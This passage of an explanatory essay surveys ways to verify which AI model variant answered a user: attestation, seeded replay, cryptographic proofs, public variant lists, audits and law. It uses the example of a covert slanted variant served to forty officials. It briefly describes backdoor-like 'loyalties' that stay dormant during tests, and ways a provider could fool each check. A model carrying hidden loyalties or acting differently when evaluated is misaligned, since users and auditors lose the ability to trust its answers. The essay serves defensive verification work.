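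*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running API routers inside TEEs, warns that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A TEE would run a router that sends forty officials to a special variant just as reliably as one that doesn't. Someone therefore has to read the source code, build the software from it, and check that its measurement matches the attested one.

Cai and colleagues point out that attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer. The security company CENSUS evaluated graphics chips with these features and found built-in software that outsiders can't verify independently. The connection can also be a weak point. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that an attacker could let a device verify a genuine server, then silently divert the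 device's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affected several products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built the best-known consumer service of this kind, for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes all the software and records its measurements in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces that the company is releasing source code for parts of the system, including the program on the phone that enforces this check. The check is automatic, so officials who have never heard of attestation get the same protection as researchers.

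Apple also tried to make it impossible to single out a user, an approach it calls "target diffusion". The phone leaves the user's identity out of what Apple's load balancers see. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without showing who sent it, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The load balancer then offers the phone a group of servers without knowing whose phone it is. This is meant to keep an attacker who has taken over one server from steering a chosen person's data there. It would also stop a router outside the protected servers from sending forty officials to a special variant, because the router couldn't tell which requests were theirs.

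A rule inside the protected servers could still react to the text of a request, such as a question about a certain mine, but the rule would have to be in the published software or in the model. The request specifies which model to use, so the phone makes part of the decision that a router makes in other systems. To target someone at that point, Apple would have to change the software on the phone, which it also controls.

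Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after entering it in the log, so a targeted rule could run for a month and be removed before any researcher had read it. But the log entry would remain, and Apple would have to publish the corresponding software or openly break its promise.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. Attestation of parts that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest manufacturer could not defeat it alone. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

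For the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute, Google relied on an outside auditor and promised more attestation later. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open alternative, calls the service's assurances difficult to verify. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software in September 2026, and devices will be able to check the software before they send personal data. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes anonymous routing and transparency reports inside the app.

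These companies built their systems mainly to keep user data private. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, estimated about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch similar systems by mid-2027. Even if they do, they could attest their software without revealing which system prompt or adapter each user gets.

### Attesting the weights, the prompt and the rules

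To cover the whole variant, the provider would have to measure everything that can change an answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shows how much of this is possible. The system hashes the weights, including an adapter, once at startup and reuses the result for every request. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the weights, the system prompt and the input. If two officials received answers with different prompt hashes, they would know that their configurations differed, even if neither could read the prompts.

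The remaining parts are the steering vectors, sampling settings, filters and routing rules. The ordinary software measurement covers the code that applies them, but may not cover files that the code loads later. A rule stored in a separate database could change without changing the measurement, so the provider would also have to hash each settings file and run the router inside a TEE.

Personal information makes it harder to compare prompts by their hashes, because prompts that contain different users' saved facts will have different hashes even if the provider is honest. A provider could hash a template with marked gaps and let the user's device check what goes into them. Without that check, a provider could put an instruction such as "reassure this user about the copper mine" in a gap meant for the user's name.

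The slowdown from using a TEE seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced throughput by less than 3%, though the first word of an answer took 79 milliseconds instead of 68. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. The slowdown could be different for a much larger model spread over many chips.

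Suitable hardware is also still becoming available. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described Google's first cloud system to combine its own AI chips with hardware-enforced isolation. Google had not published key security details, and according to its documentation, customers still could not attach those chips to its confidential machines. Anthropic runs some of its service on Google's AI chips, so this affects how soon it could attest all of its answers.

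For a closed model, a user can also learn from a hash only that the weights are the same as before, or the same as someone else's, not whether they contain a loyalty. *PAL*M* (2026) addresses part of the problem by having a trusted authority supply reference values for a property of the model, such as how the company trained it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a TEE that runs a safety test and publishes the result with the model's hash. A user can later get a signed statement linking the same model, the test result, her question and the answer. This would prevent a company from submitting one model for evaluation and serving another, but it would not reveal a loyalty that stayed dormant during the test, as the ones Lamerton and Roger planted mostly did.

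A much simpler option, which needs no special hardware, is for the company to sign a receipt for each answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes such receipts for model APIs and lists what they don't verify, including hidden prompts and the exact weights. A receipt from a dishonest company proves only that the company signed it. But an official who kept her receipts would have evidence that the company couldn't later deny, and an auditor could compare them with the company's logs.

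### Recomputing a sample of answers

A provider can also commit in advance to a model and configuration, and record the inputs, outputs and random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's "random" choices). A checker then reruns a sample of the requests on the same model and compares the outputs.

Exact comparison doesn't work because of the rounding differences that also affect tests from outside. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same engine answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and produced 80 different outputs. The paper's own method tolerates such small differences.

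It uses a common way of choosing words. The model gives every possible next word *i* a score ℓᵢ, and the software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, scaled by the temperature *T*. The word with the highest total wins:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T \cdot g_i$$

A checker with the same seed gets the same noise. If her model picks the word *t̂* and the provider reported *t\**, she records the gap

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}$$

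In an invented example at temperature 1, the model scores "safe" at 1.5 and "polluted" at 2.0. The noise adds 0.1 to "safe" and 0.3 to "polluted", bringing the totals to 1.6 and 2.3, so the model should output "polluted". If the provider reports "safe", the gap between the totals is 0.7. Rounding errors mostly produce no gap or a tiny one; in the experiments, more than 98% of words matched exactly.

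Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each configuration. They averaged the gaps over batches of tokens and held false positives at 1%. Large changes, such as 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, usually showed up within 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting that the model's working memory was stored in 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the checker used the same hardware as the provider, but not when the pool of honest answers came from different types of chip.

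The checker reads a finished answer in one pass and typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as a model generating one. Replaying 1% of all answers would therefore add perhaps 0.2% to 0.3% to a provider's computing. The rank test described earlier needs far more computing per question.

This method suits the threat well because the checker examines answers that real people received instead of answers to test questions. If the officials' variant had a hidden instruction, a replay without it should pick different words only in the passages about the mine. Karvonen and colleagues did not test hidden prompts, so it is unclear how many tokens a checker would need to detect one.

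A dishonest provider can get around the check if it chooses the seed. Suppose the honest model describes the mine reassuringly in 5% of its answers. The provider could try seeds until it got a reassuring answer, after about 20 attempts on average, and send that one to the official. Every word of it would pass the replay. So the provider must not control the seed. In the system that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, the seed comes from a number that the user's software supplies.

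Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares short fingerprints of the model's internal signals. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it shows only that the advertised model could have produced these signals while processing this text. A provider could have another model write a slanted answer, then run the advertised model over it to produce a perfect fingerprint. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters. These have a similar limit, because a proof that the standard version reproduces the answer is no evidence that the original run took place.

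The checker needs the model's weights. For Claude or GPT-6, that would limit the check to the company itself or an auditor it trusts with them. DiFR, which has a co-author at Anthropic, presents its method partly as a way for developers to check their own servers. Users of open models can already try this check by requesting answers generated without randomness and recomputing them, but a provider could serve those requests honestly and cheat on the rest.

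### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let anyone check which model produced an answer without access to the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that it can't later match to a different model. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced the text. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns nothing else, so the weights stay secret.

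The obstacle to cryptographic verification has been slow proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a single run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Newer systems are much faster. Solberg's Sable proved 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices, or about $16 per million tokens.

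Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. To make the arithmetic exact, Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. A company would have to serve this version, because a proof about it proves nothing certain about the original. For Qwen2.5, the whole-number version's most likely next word matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard exams.

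Anthropic has built a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, and proves about 111 tokens per second on one chip. By default, each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next word, so it doesn't establish that the model wrote a whole reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to read the same text.

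Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid both the heavy computation and the whole-number version of the model. The provider runs its ordinary software, and the proof covers a random sample of the computation within rounding limits. The public commitment includes the weights, the hidden system prompts and the rule for choosing words, which make up most of the configuration a covert variant would change.

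But the sampling can miss a slanted answer. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by swapping the model, and says that small tampering may go undetected. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Changing only three words might be enough to reassure a tax inspector. So far Song has proved full runs mostly on small models, and one part of the zero-knowledge argument is unresolved.

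| Method | Main cost | Can an outsider check a closed model? | Main gap for a covert variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation (Cai and colleagues) | Under 3% of throughput on a busy server | Yes, if the provider publishes its software and the hashes | Trust in the chip, and settings outside the measurement |
| Recomputing with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | One fast pass for each answer checked | No, the checker needs the weights | Answers missing from the logs |
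| Exact proof (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times the original computing | No, since proofs gradually reveal the weights | Applies only to the whole-number version |
| Sampled proof (Song) | Grows with the number of samples | Yes, in principle | Changes to a small share of the words |

Some researchers accept weaker guarantees. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method that adds about 1% to a 13-billion-parameter model's running time and lets users check the result in 12 milliseconds, but doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct. An auditor with limited money may well find it more useful to run cheap checks on many answers than to get a perfect proof of one.

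### Showing that everyone gets the same variant

Suppose the official in the mine case receives a valid proof with every answer, showing that a specific committed variant wrote the text. If the provider committed to two variants, one for the public and one for the forty officials, it could supply valid proofs for both. The official also needs to know whether her variant is on the list of variants that anyone might get, and why she got it.

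Verifying which variant a user gets requires a public list of permitted variants. Each entry would contain hashes of the weights, adapters, system prompt and settings, and the condition under which a user gets that variant. The provider could keep the prompt secret by publishing only its hash, and show the text to an auditor. If the provider had a rule giving forty accounts a different variant, that rule would have to be on the list, or those users' devices would reject the answers.

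The list must also be the same for everyone, or a provider could show the officials a list with the special variant and auditors a list without it. Public logs guard against this by hashing all entries together in a tree to produce a single short value, the root, which changes if any entry does. In a log with a million entries, a device needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to check that an entry belongs under the root. Devices and independent monitors can detect different versions of the list by comparing their roots.

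A user's device could also check how the company assigned that user to a test group. If the company publishes the rule it uses to hash account numbers into groups, the device can repeat the calculation. In the earlier example, account 20417 got 37, so its owner should never see a variant reserved for results 00 to 04. If she does, the company did not follow the published rule.

Checks on users' own devices reach accounts that no tester holds. If a share *c* of all devices checks, the chance that at least one of the forty officials' devices does so is

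$$P = 1 - (1-c)^{40}$$

If 1% of devices run the check, the chance of detecting a special variant is 33%, and at 5% it is 87%. Reaching 87% by sampling accounts at random would take tens of millions of users. The provider could still limit the special variant to people whose software doesn't check, so the check should be on for everyone, as it is on Apple's phones. Failed checks would also have to be reported, since an official who sees an error message may simply try again.

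Even a complete check would miss a loyalty in the weights shared by all users. The variant would be on the list and every proof would be valid, but the model would still slant its answers for anyone who mentioned the ministry. Auditors would know from the list which weights to examine, but they would have to find the loyalty with the methods that worked poorly in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, or by inspecting the training data.

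### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor inside the company doesn't need new cryptography. She can read the routing rules, provided that the company shows her all of them.

| What to ask for | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every routing rule and experiment now in force | Conditions on an account number, employer or network address | A filter or feature switch may do the same job outside the router |
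| The number of accounts that each rule affects | Very small groups, such as forty people | Approved security customers also form small groups |
| The change history, including deleted rules | A rule that ran for one month, or stopped the day before the audit | Someone with enough access may have edited the history |
| The approvals for each change | Who asked for the rule and what reason they gave | The stated reason may be false |
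| Hashes of all weights, adapters and prompts that live servers loaded | A variant that never went through safety evaluation | Two variants can share all their files and differ in a setting |
| A sample of production requests, replayed | Answers that the declared variant would probably not have written | The company may have left requests out of the logs |

The auditor should probably start with the rules that affect the fewest accounts. An experiment that covers 5% of users is unlikely to target anyone in particular, but a rule for forty accounts needs an explanation. A good explanation will usually be easy to check, because the customers concerned will know about it and the auditor could call a few of them.

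The auditor should sample logs as carefully as accounts. If the forty officials send 400 of a billion daily requests, a random sample of a million has only a 33% chance of including any of theirs. Replaying requests from a few dozen ministry accounts would work far better, just as an outsider would do better with a few dozen volunteers there. She should choose groups that a principal might want to influence, without telling the company in advance which ones. She should also score each answer separately, because one strange answer would barely change the average of a million normal ones.

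To find missing requests, she can compare the logs with other teams' records. If billing shows 50,000 requests from the ministry and the log contains 49,600, someone has to account for the other 400. Signed receipts or copies of conversations that users saved themselves would be a better check because the company can't change them.

The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent at least 85 person-days reviewing the architecture, encryption and attestation of Google's Private AI Compute. In a separate review of Meta's WhatsApp summaries, NCC Group (2025) reported 21 findings, including an unnecessary network connection through which private data could have left the protected server. The firm concluded that full verifiability would require all files and programs to be open source and covered by attestation. Both reviews were about privacy. An auditor looking for covert variants could use much the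 same access, but would also need people who understand the router and the training data.

Reading real conversations intrudes on users' privacy. The auditor can avoid most of this by having software replay the requests and show her only the answers that differ by an unusually large amount. She should also talk privately with the engineers who built the rules, since they may be willing to explain something the records don't show.

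### What the law requires

The main AI laws give users little right to know which variant answered them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but not to name the model or configuration. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate such a model and request access to it, including its source code. These powers could help a regulator who already suspected a problem, though they are written for models rather than for the routing in a product.

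A covert loyalty might break a different part of the Act, Article 5, which bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The officials' variant could fall under this ban if its advice led to polluted drinking water, but giving free users a cheaper model in the evening almost certainly would not. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. But a company would normally assess the model it releases, so a variant for forty people could go unassessed.

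The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving auditors the serving configuration. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors access to the relevant data. Regulators can also require an explanation of how a service's algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data. These duties cover a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot or a search function within it.

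California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety information when they release a new or substantially modified model. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, defined by harms such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A new system prompt for forty officials would probably not count as a substantially modified model, and bad advice about one mine would not reach the threshold for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach. Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, dealt mainly with who does the checking. SB 813 would have let independent organisations certify developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a register of AI auditors, which is useful only if companies have to give the auditors access.

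General consumer law may be more useful against a silent substitution. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Commission looks at whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A paid product that shows one model's name while another model answers fits that description fairly well, and a vague clause in the terms of use might not excuse it. The Commission can also demand internal documents, so it could obtain the routing rules in an investigation even though no law requires the company to publish them.

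Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* reports on a proposed class action by two users of the AI search company Perplexity, who allege that the company draws customers into fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" reduces what they can use partway through, without notice. The case concerns reduced services rather than a hidden change of model. A similar lawsuit over a substituted model could help auditors, because American courts can order a company to hand over internal records if a case gets far enough. The plaintiffs would first need some evidence of their own, such as a server record showing the wrong model.
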